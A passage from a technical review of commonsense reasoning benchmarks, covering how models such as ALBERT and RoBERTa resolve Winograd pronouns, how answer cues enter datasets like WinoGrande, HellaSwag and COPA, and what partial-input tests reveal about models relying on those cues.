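| ALBERT-xxlarge | 31.5 | 81.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4 | 51.0 | – | – |
| GPT-4 with written reasoning | 67.3 | – | – |
| People | 94.1 | – | – |

Guessing at random on each sentence would earn 25% on the strict score. BERT and RoBERTa fall below this because they usually prefer the same candidate in both twins. ALBERT, a BERT variant, also does this in half of all pairs, because the context word shifts its preference the right way but not far enough to change the answer. The figure for people must combine several answers per sentence, since single answers were right only 87% of the time.

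The researchers could not examine the internal vectors of the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so they concentrated on ALBERT-xxlarge, the best of the open models they tested. ALBERT also uses the same weights in all 12 layers, which makes its head 8 easier to follow from one layer to the next.

### From the context word to the pronoun

The main analysis covers the 58 of 200 pairs that ALBERT got right under the strict score with either cue. In the early layers, only a swap at the context word ("successful" or "available") changes the answer. Swaps at the pronoun start to matter from layer 6, at the remaining words of the sentence from layer 7, and at the two candidates from layer 9. The effect of swapping the context word begins to fade around layer 9.

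To find out which attention heads move the information, the researchers swapped the parts of each head separately. A head compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at the others to set its attention weights. It then passes on value vectors from the positions it attends to. Swapping the output of 23 of the 64 heads had a significant effect in at least one layer and position. Five of them illustrate the main route:

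1. Heads 8 and 11 carry information from the context word to other words in the sentence. In the example about Paul and George, early effects appear at "tried to call" and at a comma, where the model may collect information about the whole phrase.
2. Heads 45 and 53 pass it on to the two candidates.
3. In the last layer, head 60 attends from the pronoun to one of the candidates, which settles the answer.

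The context word also seems to affect the pronoun more directly, since the pronoun shows an effect before the candidates do. In all the models tested, some information flowed from the context word to the pronoun, but only the larger models also sent information through the candidates and the rest of the sentence. This longer route doesn't guarantee good answers, since RoBERTa-large has it and still gets only one pair in eight right.

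Grammatical information takes a shorter path. When the verb is the only cue, swaps at the pronoun have the largest effect from about layer 7 onwards, and swaps elsewhere have little effect. Some heads are used in both routes, so the routes are only partly separate. Head 8, for example, moves information from the verb directly to the pronoun when the verb is the cue. Some of the difference between the routes may arise because the verb is right next to the pronoun, while the context word comes later.

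### Situation model or word preference

The route shows that ALBERT uses the context word together with other parts of the sentence, but the information the route carries could be quite simple. Yamakoshi and colleagues themselves raise the main alternative, that the heads might carry only a preference between two words and nothing about the situation. Given "___ was tasty", a model will prefer "pie" to "boat" regardless of the rest of the sentence.

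The synonym condition partly addresses this objection. Swapping vectors between "accessible" and "available" had no significant effect, so the results don't come merely from inserting a different word's vector. However, "delicious" favours "pie" just as "tasty" does, so swapping those two would have no effect under either explanation.

To check more directly for word preferences, the researchers took each sentence's context word and chose the candidate whose input vector, before any layer had processed it, was more similar to the context word's. This method solved only 15.5% or 16.5% of the 200 pairs, depending on the similarity measure. Of the 63 pairs that ALBERT got right with the context cue, the method solved 9 or 10. Simple similarity between words therefore explains few of the correct answers, though later layers could contain associations that are not visible in the input vectors.

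Pairs with two personal names are harder to explain by word preference, because "successful" has no particular link to "Paul". A model might still have learned that after "tried to… but", the person who "wasn't successful" is usually the subject of "tried". This pattern relates roles in an event, but it covers only a very small part of a situation. Yamakoshi and colleagues accept that resolving a pronoun may need only a minimal situation model, and they leave open whether ALBERT builds a genuine one.

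Changing one place at a time also limits what the experiment can find. If two heads carry the same information and either is enough, swapping one changes nothing and the method misses both. If an effect needs two heads together, the method counts each as a separate contributor. Testing every combination is impractical because 64 heads form about 18 quintillion subsets, even before considering layers. The 23 heads are therefore places where a single change matters, and the full mechanism may include others.

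### Answering from attention weights alone

If head 60 determines the answer by attending to one candidate, a model's choice should be predictable from its attention weights alone. Tikhonov and Ryabinin (2021), in *It's All in the Heads*, tested this on 3,961 Winograd items in six languages. They took XLM-R-Large, a multilingual masked model with 384 heads, and trained a linear classifier on its attention weights between the hidden pronoun and each candidate.

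| Method, with XLM-R-Large | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Comparing the candidates' probabilities, no training | 59.2 |
| Classifier on all 384 heads | 66.7 |
| Classifier on five heads useful across languages | 66.3 |
| Classifier on five random heads | 63.9 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 74.7 |

The trained methods learned from English items and were tested on the other five languages. Tikhonov and Ryabinin conclude that a small set of heads accounts for most of the performance in every language. The classifier results support this only weakly, because five random heads do almost as well. Better support comes from a simpler method that needs no training and counts how many heads favour each candidate. Its accuracy rose from 56.2% with all heads to 65.6% with the five selected heads, compared with 56.6% for random heads. The selection used labelled items from all six languages,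 which may have raised the accuracy somewhat.

Training can also make a model's attention favour one candidate more strongly. In *Attention-based Contrastive Learning for Winograd Schemas*, Klein and Nabi (2021) trained RoBERTa-large to attend more to one candidate in one twin sentence and to the other candidate in the other twin, without labels showing which was correct. In the last three layers, the average gap in attention between the right and the wrong candidate grew from 0.02 to 0.31. Accuracy rose from 67.7% to 84.1% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, but only from 53.7% to 60.8% on WinoGrande.

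RoBERTa evidently had useful information that its original attention pattern did not use. But attention weights show only which candidate the pronoun is linked to. A strong link could come from a situation model or from a preference for "pie" over "boat", and a classifier trained on the weights would score the same in either case.

### Reference and belief in larger models

GPT-style models can't use ALBERT's route unchanged. They process text from left to right, so they can combine "successful" with the candidates only at that word or later.

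Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, studied a related choice in Qwen3-1.7B, a left-to-right model. After "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", the likely next word is "them". Replacing "sister" with "bike" makes "her" more likely. Heads in the middle layers gather information about which people or things belong together. Two heads in layer 23 then attend to the candidates and determine the pronoun. Swapping the keys or values at "sister" strongly lowered the probability of "them", while swapping the query at the last word did not. In ALBERT, which candidate head 60 selects also depends on its keys at the candidates.

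The similarity supports a two-stage picture in which a model first attaches information to the candidates and then selects among them. But the task is easier than a Winograd schema, because knowing that a sister is a person and a bike isn't may be enough to solve it. The researchers also aren't certain that these heads deal only with reference.

Stories about beliefs give stronger evidence that models track which character goes with which object. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) examined Llama-3-70B in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. In one story, Bob fills a container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. When asked what Carla believes is in her container, the model answers "coffee". In a second story, Carla goes first and fills her container with tea.

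The researchers copied the vector at the last token from the second story into the first. From layer 56 onwards, the model answered "tea", as expected if the vector already contained the drink. Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both questions. The vector in these layers seems to hold a reference to "the first drink", which the model then looks up in the story it is given. A direct association between Carla and a drink wouldn't produce "beer". The same mechanism appeared in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B.

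Order of mention is a minimal kind of structure, and models also use others. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters identify items by position well at the beginning and end of a text but poorly in the middle, where they also rely on two other signals.

A model can also keep a belief apart from the facts. After "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", it should answer "blue" about Anna's belief and "red" about the cup. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, found that three seven-billion-parameter models store both colours in the same form. Separate information at the question determines which colour the model retrieves. They varied the order of the two statements so that a model couldn't answer correctly by always repeating the last colour. Their method trains a map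 to find the relevant part of each vector, but such a map can create an effect that the model doesn't normally use. They therefore compared the parts it found with random parts, and tested what happened when they removed the parts it found.

### Keeping track of changes

A situation model in the psychological sense also changes as the story goes on. Two 2026 studies tested whether language models track such changes, using descriptions of objects in boxes followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1". Both found that the language models work out the current state of the boxes mainly when they reach the question.

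Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, trained probes on CodeLlama-13B's vector for the last word of the question. The probes were nearly 90% accurate at predicting whether an object was in the box asked about, but less than 30% accurate at predicting which of all the boxes held each mentioned object. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used interchange interventions on stories in which two boxes swap contents. They found that Gemma 2 9B kept the original pairings and applied the swap when it looked up the answer. Using 38 of its 672 attention heads was enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

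Computing an answer on demand can still be a sound use of structure, but Tang and colleagues also found a shortcut. When an object is removed from one box, the models mark it as removed from every box. This works on the usual test because no object appears in two boxes. The researchers then wrote stories in which the hat is in Box 3 but the instruction is to remove it from Box 0. Asked about Box 3, CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the hat in 84% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%.

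Templates make such experiments possible, but *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) argues that circuits found on artificial tasks may not be the ones models use to understand ordinary stories.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, used questions closer to those in a commonsense benchmark. One reads: "The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets ___." The right answer is "colder", but both people and models often miss it. The researchers identified some neurons (single units in the network) that respond mainly to a problem's abstract structure and others that respond mainly to its particular content. Disturbing the content-sensitive neurons reduced the match between the models' answers and people's more than disturbing the structure-sensitive ones did.

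This is evidence against assuming that a human-like answer comes from an abstract model of the situation, though the evidence applies less clearly to the most accurate models. Gemma 4 12B matched people's answers best but got only 61% right, while people got 71%. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 got 90% and 87% right, but their answers resembled people's less.

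## How answer cues enter a dataset and why training picks them up

A model can take a shortcut on a benchmark only if some feature of the questions or options occurs with the right answer more often than chance. These artefacts get in despite designers' efforts to keep them out, because people who write many questions repeat themselves, programs that write wrong options produce text in a distinctive style, and some topics have a usual answer.

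### Where artefacts come from

Sakaguchi and colleagues paid crowd workers 40 cents for each pair of sentences they wrote for WinoGrande. They expected workers who invented pairs from scratch to keep reusing the same formulas, so they required each pair to include a word from a randomly chosen WikiHow article. Topics became more varied, but workers still reused some formulas. In one pair, William can climb only beginner walls, Jason climbs advanced ones, and "he" is either very weak or very strong. Matching the negative word with the worse climber and the positive word with the better one solves both sentences. The same kind of matching solves another pair, in which a monkey loves balls but ignores blocks because it finds "them" either exciting or dull.

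Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ, but Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) point out in *Competency Problems* that it doesn't help if the instructions push all of them towards the same phrases.

Wrong options are another source of answer cues. For *SWAG* (2018), the predecessor of HellaSwag, a small recurrent language model generated the wrong endings, while the right ones came from video captions. A classifier that can distinguish machine-written from human-written text can pick the right ending without predicting what happens next in the scene.

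Some cues enter a dataset without anyone making a mistake. *Deep learning evaluation using deep linguistic processing* (2017) gives the example of the question "What covers the ground?" in a test about photographs. "Snow" is a safe answer even without looking at the picture, because of what people tend to photograph.

### A test for single-word cues

Gardner and colleagues start from a strict assumption, that no single word should carry any information about the right answer. They then measure how far each word departs from this. If a word occurs *n* times and goes with a given answer at an observed rate *p̂*, and the chance rate is *p*₀, then

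$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a random deviation. Suppose a word occurs in 400 options of a balanced two-option test, each from a different question, and 240 of those options are correct. The observed rate is 0.6, the chance rate is 0.5, and the standard error is √(0.25/400) = 0.025. So *z* = 0.1/0.025 = 4.

For a word that someone suspected in advance, a *z* of 4 is strong evidence, since chance alone produces a *z* above 2.33 only 1% of the time. Searching a whole vocabulary requires a higher threshold. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words, and at the 1% level 280 of them would pass by chance. They divided the 1% by the number of words, which raises the threshold to about 5, so the word in the example would no longer pass.

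They also model how a writer's habit produces such a rate. Suppose a writer thinks of questions in which the word is equally likely to be in the right or the wrong option, but discards a share *r* of those that have it in the wrong one and thinks of another question instead. For every right option with the word, 1 − *r* wrong ones remain, so the rate becomes

$$\hat p\approx\frac{1}{1+(1-r)}=\frac{1}{2-r}$$

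A rate of 0.6 corresponds to *r* = 1/3. If the same writers produce four times as many questions, the rate stays at 0.6 and *z* doubles to 8. The cue is therefore just as strong in the bigger dataset, and it is easier to detect and easier for a model to learn.

In SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it, Gardner and colleagues found many more such words than earlier studies had. Those studies concentrated on extreme cases such as "nobody", which almost always marks a contradiction. The words with the highest *z* for the neutral label were "for" and "to", which are only weakly associated with it but occur very often. Such weak associations still affected a fine-tuned ALBERT model. When its whole input was a single word, the model gave the label associated with that word a probability 8 to 15 percentage points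 higher for high-*z* words than for low-*z* words. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

*CKBP v2* (2023) applied the same test to its commonsense dataset of everyday statements labelled plausible or implausible. The dataset did much better, with 83 of 3,852 words flagged.

A cue with a high *z* is not necessarily unfair. In a task about which word a prepositional phrase belongs to, Gardner and colleagues' test flagged "have" followed by "of", where English grammar nearly dictates the answer. A dataset can still contain unfair cues when every word has a low *z*, because a cue can depend on a combination of words, as in the climbing example.

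### "Not" in a test of arguments

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task gives a claim and a reason, and asks which of two statements connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, fine-tuned BERT on this task 20 times. The best run scored 77%, close to the 80% scored by people without training. The word "not" was an obvious candidate for an answer cue. In about 800 of the 1,210 training questions, "not" appears in only one of the two statements, and 65% of the time that statement is the correct one. Compared with an even split, this gives a *z* of about 8.5.

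In the test questions, however, choosing the statement with "not" is correct only 52% of the time, so this word alone can't explain BERT's score. When Niven and Kao gave BERT only the two statements, without the claim or reason, its best run still reached 71%, so it must have used other cues as well. They found weaker cues in common words such as "is" and "do", and in pairs such as "will not".

Niven and Kao could cancel all of these cues at once because each wrong statement in the task supports the opposite of the claim. If the claim becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the wrong statement becomes the right one. They added a copy of every test question with the claim reversed, so that each statement is right once and wrong once. A model that uses only the statements gives the same answer to both versions and scores exactly 50%. BERT, trained on the original questions, averaged 50% and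 reached 53% at best.

Niven and Kao conclude that BERT learned nothing about understanding arguments. Its drop to chance on the balanced questions is strong evidence that the 77% came from cues. But those questions also depend on negation, which BERT handles badly, as its completions for "Birds cannot ___" showed, so it might have failed them even if it had learned a little about arguments.

### "A" in COPA

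In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019) looked for similar cues in COPA, the test about causes and results. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its owner.) The most widespread cue was the word "a", which appears in only one option in 106 of the 500 training questions. That option is correct in 57.5% of those 106 questions.

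The evidence here is much weaker than for "not", because *z* is only about 1.55, which could easily be chance. Better evidence that COPA has cues of some kind is that RoBERTa scored 59.6% on the test after training on the options alone, without the premise.

Kavumba and colleagues called a test question easy if this options-only model got it right in all three runs, and hard otherwise. They then wrote a new premise for every training question so that the wrong option became right. For example, one original premise is that the stain came out of the shirt, with the options "I bleached the shirt" and "I patched the shirt". The new premise is that the shirt no longer had a hole. The balanced training set contains both versions of each question, so every option is right once and wrong once.

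| Model | Training data | All (%) | 190 easy (%) | 310 hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Original, 500 questions | 76.5 | 83.9 | 71.9 |
| BERT-large | Balanced, 500 | 74.3 | 76.8 | 72.8 |
| BERT-large | Balanced, 1,000 | 74.5 | 74.7 | 74.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | Original, 500 | 87.7 | 91.6 | 85.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | Balanced, 500 | 86.1 | 87.4 | 85.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | Balanced, 1,000 | 89.0 | 88.9 | 89.0 |

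BERT scored 12 points higher on the easy questions than on the hard ones, but this gap almost disappeared when it was trained on the full balanced set. The easy questions may also have been easier for other reasons, since one older method that never trained on COPA did better on them too. But that wouldn't explain why the gap shrank when the training data changed, so BERT had very probably been using cues. RoBERTa had a smaller gap, which also disappeared.

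With the same number of training questions, balancing hardly changed the scores on hard questions. Those scores rose when the models trained on 1,000 questions, but the extra examples may account for the gains. Balancing seems to have removed the benefit of the cues without teaching the models much new.

BERT lost only two points overall, whereas it fell to chance on the argument task. Kavumba and colleagues suggest that COPA is easier. Methods that only count how often words from the premise and the option occur together in ordinary text score 65% to 71% on it. BERT therefore had another way to answer without the cues, though this may have been partly word association rather than an understanding of causes.

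### Which features training picks up

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested two conditions that might decide whether a model relies on a cue or on the target, the feature that determines the answer. The conditions were how easily the model can extract each feature after pretraining and how many training examples contradict the cue.

They measured ease of extraction by minimum description length (MDL). Starting from the pretrained model, they train a classifier for the feature on a small set of examples and let it predict the next batch. They then add that batch to the training data and repeat. Each prediction costs −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. An easily extracted feature soon gives confident, correct predictions, so its total is low. The comparison is the ratio

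$$\frac{\text{MDL(cue)}}{\text{MDL(target)}}$$

If the totals were 100 bits for the cue and 400 for the target, the ratio would be 0.25, and the cue would be much easier to extract.

The main experiment used 20 generated datasets of acceptable and unacceptable English sentences. In one type of dataset, the target was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the cue was that acceptable sentences begin with certain words, such as "often". Cue and target always occurred together in the initial 2,000 examples. The researchers then replaced some examples with unacceptable sentences that had the cue, and recorded the smallest share of replacements at which a model performed almost perfectly.

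The higher the ratio, the fewer contradicting examples a model needed. The rank correlation between the two was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was easier to extract than the cue, models used the target even if no training example contradicted the cue. A likely reason is that fine-tuning changes a model mainly in response to its errors. Once an easily extracted cue gives the right answer to nearly every example, few errors remain to push the model towards the target.

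This fits the earlier finding that a few hundred extra sentence pairs stopped BERT from relying on word overlap, provided that BERT could already extract subjects and objects easily. In the argument task, by contrast, the cue "not" pointed to the wrong answer in about a third of the training questions where it applied. BERT therefore had plenty of evidence against the cue, but the meaning of the arguments was probably much harder to extract.

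Lovering and colleagues did not change how extractable a feature was, so they did not establish that extractability causes the preference. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports a similar preference when models learn from rewards instead of labelled answers. Training a model to stop using a cue doesn't necessarily remove the cue from its vectors. According to *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), such training made the cues easier to extract.

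### AfLite, the filter behind WinoGrande

Counting words can't find every cue, so Sakaguchi and colleagues used a filter called AfLite that needs no list of suspects. The workers had written 77,000 questions, and about 53,000 remained after other workers had checked them. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of these, discarded those questions, and used the model to compute a vector for each of the other 47,000. AfLite then works as follows:

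1. Choose 10,000 questions at random, train a linear classifier to predict the answers from the vectors, and let it answer all the other questions. Do this 64 times with different random choices.
2. Give each question a score, the share of these predictions that were correct. At the start, a question is left out of training about 50 times. If the classifiers get it right in 45 of the 50, its score is 0.9.
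3. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, provided they score at least 0.75.
4. Repeat with the remaining questions. Stop when fewer than 500 reach 0.75 or fewer than 10,000 questions are left.

This left 12,282 questions. The filter removed the climbing and monkey pairs, which a filter based on single words tends to miss. Sakaguchi and colleagues also measured how much the distribution of the vectors differs between questions whose answer is the first option and questions whose answer is the second. AfLite reduced this difference from 2.53 to 0.12, while a filter based on single words reduced it only to 2.42. A large drop is unsurprising, because AfLite used the same vectors to choose which questions to remove.

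A model can predict the answer to a question because of an artefact or because it knows the relevant fact, and AfLite removes both kinds of question. Weak climbers tend to stay on beginner walls, so the climbing pair arguably tests everyday knowledge as well as the writer's habit. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) accept in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* that the method may discard questions that are simply easy. When they applied it to SNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, but human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%.

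The result of filtering also depends on which model supplies the vectors. RoBERTa scored 71.4% on SNLI filtered with BERT vectors and 78.9% on SNLI filtered with an older type of word vector. Part of the difficulty is therefore specific to the model used for filtering. Cues that a linear classifier can't extract from the vectors may remain, and *Back to Square One* (2021) calls it unclear how free of artefacts WinoGrande is. Removing only one twin from a pair also brings back cues that pairing had cancelled.

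The training results for WinoGrande are hard to interpret for the same reason as RoBERTa's score on the Winograd sentences. RoBERTa scored at chance on the WinoGrande test after training on the 9,248 filtered questions, but 74.7% after training on 10,234 questions that included some the filter had rejected. It evidently learned something from the rejected questions that also helps on those the filter kept, but that could be usable knowledge or further cues.

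Filtered data can still be better for training. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a filtered third of SNLI and tested it on HANS sentence pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. On one kind of pair, where the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first, accuracy was 46%, compared with 28% after training on the full dataset and 20% after training on a random third.

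### Adversarial filtering of HellaSwag's endings

AfLite deletes questions, whereas the filter behind HellaSwag keeps the question and replaces its wrong endings. Zellers and colleagues first had GPT, the 2018 predecessor of GPT-2, write many endings for each scene. They then repeated these steps:

1. Split the scenes at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Fine-tune BERT-Large on the first part to tell the real ending from the generated ones.
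3. In the second part, replace the generated endings that BERT easily rejects with others from the supply.
4. Make a new split and start again, until BERT's accuracy stops falling.

Finally, crowd workers saw the real ending with five generated ones, and the researchers replaced any generated ending that seemed realistic.

The quality of the generator limits how well the filter can work. When Zellers and colleagues ran the filter on endings from the older generator used for SWAG, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, because every available ending was recognisably machine-written. With endings from GPT, it fell below 30%, near the chance level of 25%. On SWAG, shuffling the words within each ending lowered BERT's accuracy by less than ten points, so it was relying mostly on which words occurred rather than on their order.

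The human check, which discards the most convincing wrong endings, can bring back differences between real and generated endings that the filter had removed. After filtering, BERT scored 25.5% on the video scenes, but people scored only 60% because many of the generated endings were plausible. On the finished test, people scored 94% on these scenes and BERT scored 51.7%. Without the check, many questions would have had no clear answer, but it also made the real ending easier to spot.

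Even after filtering, every right ending in HellaSwag comes from a person and every wrong one from GPT, so a model stronger than the BERT filter may find traces that BERT missed. Zellers and colleagues tested this by filtering with BERT-Base and then evaluating BERT-Large, which has three times as many parameters and scored 63%. They expected that future models might solve HellaSwag through such patterns, and proposed using those models to filter a new version.

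### Simple text features and large language models

Most of this evidence concerns models fine-tuned on a benchmark's own training questions. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, asked whether similar cues exist in 19 newer benchmarks and whether large language models use them. They trained simple classifiers to predict the right answer from counts of words and word pairs, or from measures such as readability. Because the benchmarks have different numbers of options, they used Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

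$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}$$

With two options, 60% accuracy gives a κ of 0.2 and 80% gives 0.6. The classifiers exceeded a κ of 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks, and exceeded 0.6 on two of those, one about corporate lobbying and one about spatial relations. Simple features can therefore still predict many answers, even though these classifiers cannot reason about space or law.

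The evidence that large models use these features is much weaker. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared the models' accuracy on questions the simple classifiers got right with their accuracy on the rest. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the first group, but after correction for testing 11 families, the p-values were between 0.06 and 0.09. The questions the classifiers got right may also just be easier.

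A model tested zero-shot hasn't been trained on the benchmark, so it can't have learned that "not" usually marks the right answer unless its training data included similar questions. Each of the 19 benchmarks also uses the same answer options for every question, such as yes and no, and they don't include WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQA, PIQA or COPA. The nine positive results therefore don't directly apply to those five tests, where the options change with each question and can contain cues of their own.

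## What models score when part of the question is removed

A partial-input test removes part of each question, such as the scene before a HellaSwag ending, and measures how often a model still picks the right answer. A score reliably above chance shows that the remaining text contains information about the answer. It doesn't show what kind of information this is, or whether a model relies on it when it can see the whole question.

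### Entailment without the first sentence

These tests became common through work on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence implies another. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence of each pair, using its words and pairs of neighbouring words. The classifier got 67.0% right on SNLI, where always giving the most common label scores 34.3%. On MNLI it got about 53%, where always giving the most common label scores 35%.

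The cues came from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the second sentences. Besides using negation in contradictions, they often used general words such as "animal" in implied sentences and added a purpose to neutral ones. The SNLI instructions may have encouraged this, since their example described two dogs running through a field as "animals outdoors".

Gururangan and colleagues then tested models that saw both sentences. The best one scored 93.4% on the SNLI pairs the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. They conclude that such models rely heavily on artefacts. But a model that used only the classifier's cues would get all the remaining pairs wrong, so the 72.7% must come from the first sentence or from cues the classifier missed.

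Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets. On six of them, their model scored higher than always giving the most common label would. One of the other four consists of pronoun problems rewritten as sentence pairs. In one pair, the first sentence is "People raise dogs because they are obedient", and the second replaces "they" with "dogs". The model scored 49.95% on this dataset, the same as always giving the most common label.

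This chance-level score doesn't show that the second sentences contain no clues to the answer, because the model may have been too weak to find them. Each second sentence repeats the whole first sentence with the pronoun filled in, so a person could judge most of them without seeing the first. Given both sentences, the best published system at the time scored only 49.5%.

The result also depends on how the model was trained. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) removed the first sentence only at test time. BERT and RoBERTa then scored about 35% on MNLI, no better than always choosing the most common label, and the paper took this as a sign that they don't exploit the artefacts. However, a model trained on whole pairs might give the same default label whenever the first sentence is missing, whatever cues it normally uses. Training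 a model on the partial input is a better way to measure how well that input alone predicts the label.

### Two reduced versions of Winograd sentences

*Back to Square One* tested Winograd schemas in two reduced versions. The first deletes both candidates from the sentence, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The second keeps only the clause with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The model still has to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. The scores are for RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on complete WinoGrande sentences:

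| Test sentences | Complete (%) | Candidates removed (%) | Pronoun's clause only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 89.7 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
| The same, without items people had marked as guessable | 89.5 | 58.1 | 59.9 |
| WinoGrande | 71.5 | 53.1 | 53.1 |

Guessing scores 50% on average. The standard error of a guesser's score is about 3 points on the 272 sentences of the original challenge, so luck is very unlikely to explain a score of 64.9%. The standard error is about 2 points on the 568 WinoGrande sentences, so a score of 53.1% could easily be luck. WinoGrande's filter had already removed questions that were easy to predict from RoBERTa's vectors, so another model might find more cues in the remaining questions.

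The 64.9% can be converted into a rough share of sentences that the clause gives away. If the model knows the answer to a share *k* and guesses the rest, then

$$0.649=k+\frac{1-k}{2},\qquad k=2\times0.649-1\approx0.30$$

The same calculation for complete sentences gives 0.79. Cues in the pronoun's clause could therefore account for somewhat more than a third of this model's above-chance performance.

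Some of these cues involve everyday knowledge. In one item, Sam is walking with crutches after breaking both ankles, but in about a month "they should be unnecessary". The last clause is enough to show that "they" means the crutches, because crutches can become unnecessary and ankles can't, so a model needs to know something about crutches but doesn't need to work out what happened to Sam. RoBERTa also solved both trophy sentences in both reduced versions. *Back to Square One* suggests that the model may have memorized this famous example from its training data.

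### Scoring the options without the question

HellaSwag, Social IQA and PIQA have separate answer options, so an evaluator can drop the question and compare how probable the options are by themselves. Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) did this in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* with Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, and five smaller models, none of them fine-tuned on the benchmarks. They scored each option by its log-likelihood, averaged over tokens. For WinoGrande, they inserted each candidate in the blank and scored only the text from there on.

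| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Options only, 44 million parameters (%) | Options only, Gopher (%) | With the question, Gopher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 25.8 | 57.0 | 79.1 |
| WinoGrande | 50 | 48.5 | 50.8 | 71.1 |
| Social IQA | 33.3 | 35.5 | 36.3 | 50.2 |
| PIQA | 50 | 60.2 | 73.2 | 80.5 |

On WinoGrande and Social IQA, the options-only score stays near chance at every model size. On HellaSwag and PIQA it rises with size, so part of larger models' improvement on these two tests doesn't depend on the question. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are also better at exploiting surface cues. They propose judging commonsense by the difference between the last two columns, which is 22 points for HellaSwag and 7 for PIQA.

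That difference probably understates the models' knowledge. One option in the PIQA question about the outdoor pillow is to blow into a tin can and tie it with a rubber band. Anyone who knows what a tin can is like can reject this without knowing the goal. This makes the question a poor test of how methods fit goals, but a model that rejects the tin can for this reason has still used physical knowledge. Subtracting the options-only score removes credit for that knowledge along with the gains from artefacts.

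### Faulty questions in HellaSwag

In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) looked at why the right endings in HellaSwag stand out. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check all 10,042 questions in the validation set, which most evaluators use.

| Fault | All questions (%) | From video captions (%) | From WikiHow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene has language errors | 39.7 | 95.7 | 12.9 |
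| Right ending has language errors | 6.1 | 11.7 | 3.4 |
| At least one wrong ending has language errors | 39.4 | 43.5 | 37.5 |
| Right ending is nonsense | 1.5 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| At least one wrong ending is nonsense | 84.5 | 71.1 | 90.9 |
| Another ending is just as good | 21.1 | 31.3 | 16.3 |
| The official answer is not the best one | 3.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 |

Claude found only 4.9% of the questions free of faults. This figure depends on how strict the checker is. An earlier check of 300 questions, which Chizhov and colleagues cite, estimated that only 36% contain errors. Claude also had the official answer, which may have made it judge that ending more leniently.

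Errors in the wrong endings make the right one easier to find without the scene. Each question has three wrong endings, so some difference between the second and third rows is expected. But if errors were as rare in wrong endings as in right ones, only about 17% of questions would contain a faulty wrong ending (1 − 0.939³), not 39.4%. The designers intended some of this nonsense because they wanted wrong endings that people would reject. Chizhov and colleagues argue that a wrong ending should make sense by itself and fail only because it doesn't fit the scene.

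Equally good endings have the opposite effect. They lower the score of a model that chooses sensibly, because only one ending counts as correct.

The length of the endings also affects accuracy. Llama 3.2 1B got 72% of questions right when the correct ending was the longest, and 59% when a wrong ending was. One likely reason is that words become easier to predict as more text comes before them, which raises the average probability of long endings. In half of the questions, the shortest ending is more than 17% shorter than the longest.

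### HellaSwag without its scenes

Chizhov and colleagues then removed the scene and its title, keeping only the endings and any words that begin the same sentence, such as "He". They tested ten models by log-likelihood scoring. They also tested the two largest by prompting them with all four endings and asking for the number of their choice. Across these 12 tests, the models chose the same ending with and without the scene in 68% of cases on average. When the scene was replaced with "Lorem ipsum" filler text, eight small models kept 55% to 71% of their choices.

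For the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, the log-likelihood results break down as follows:

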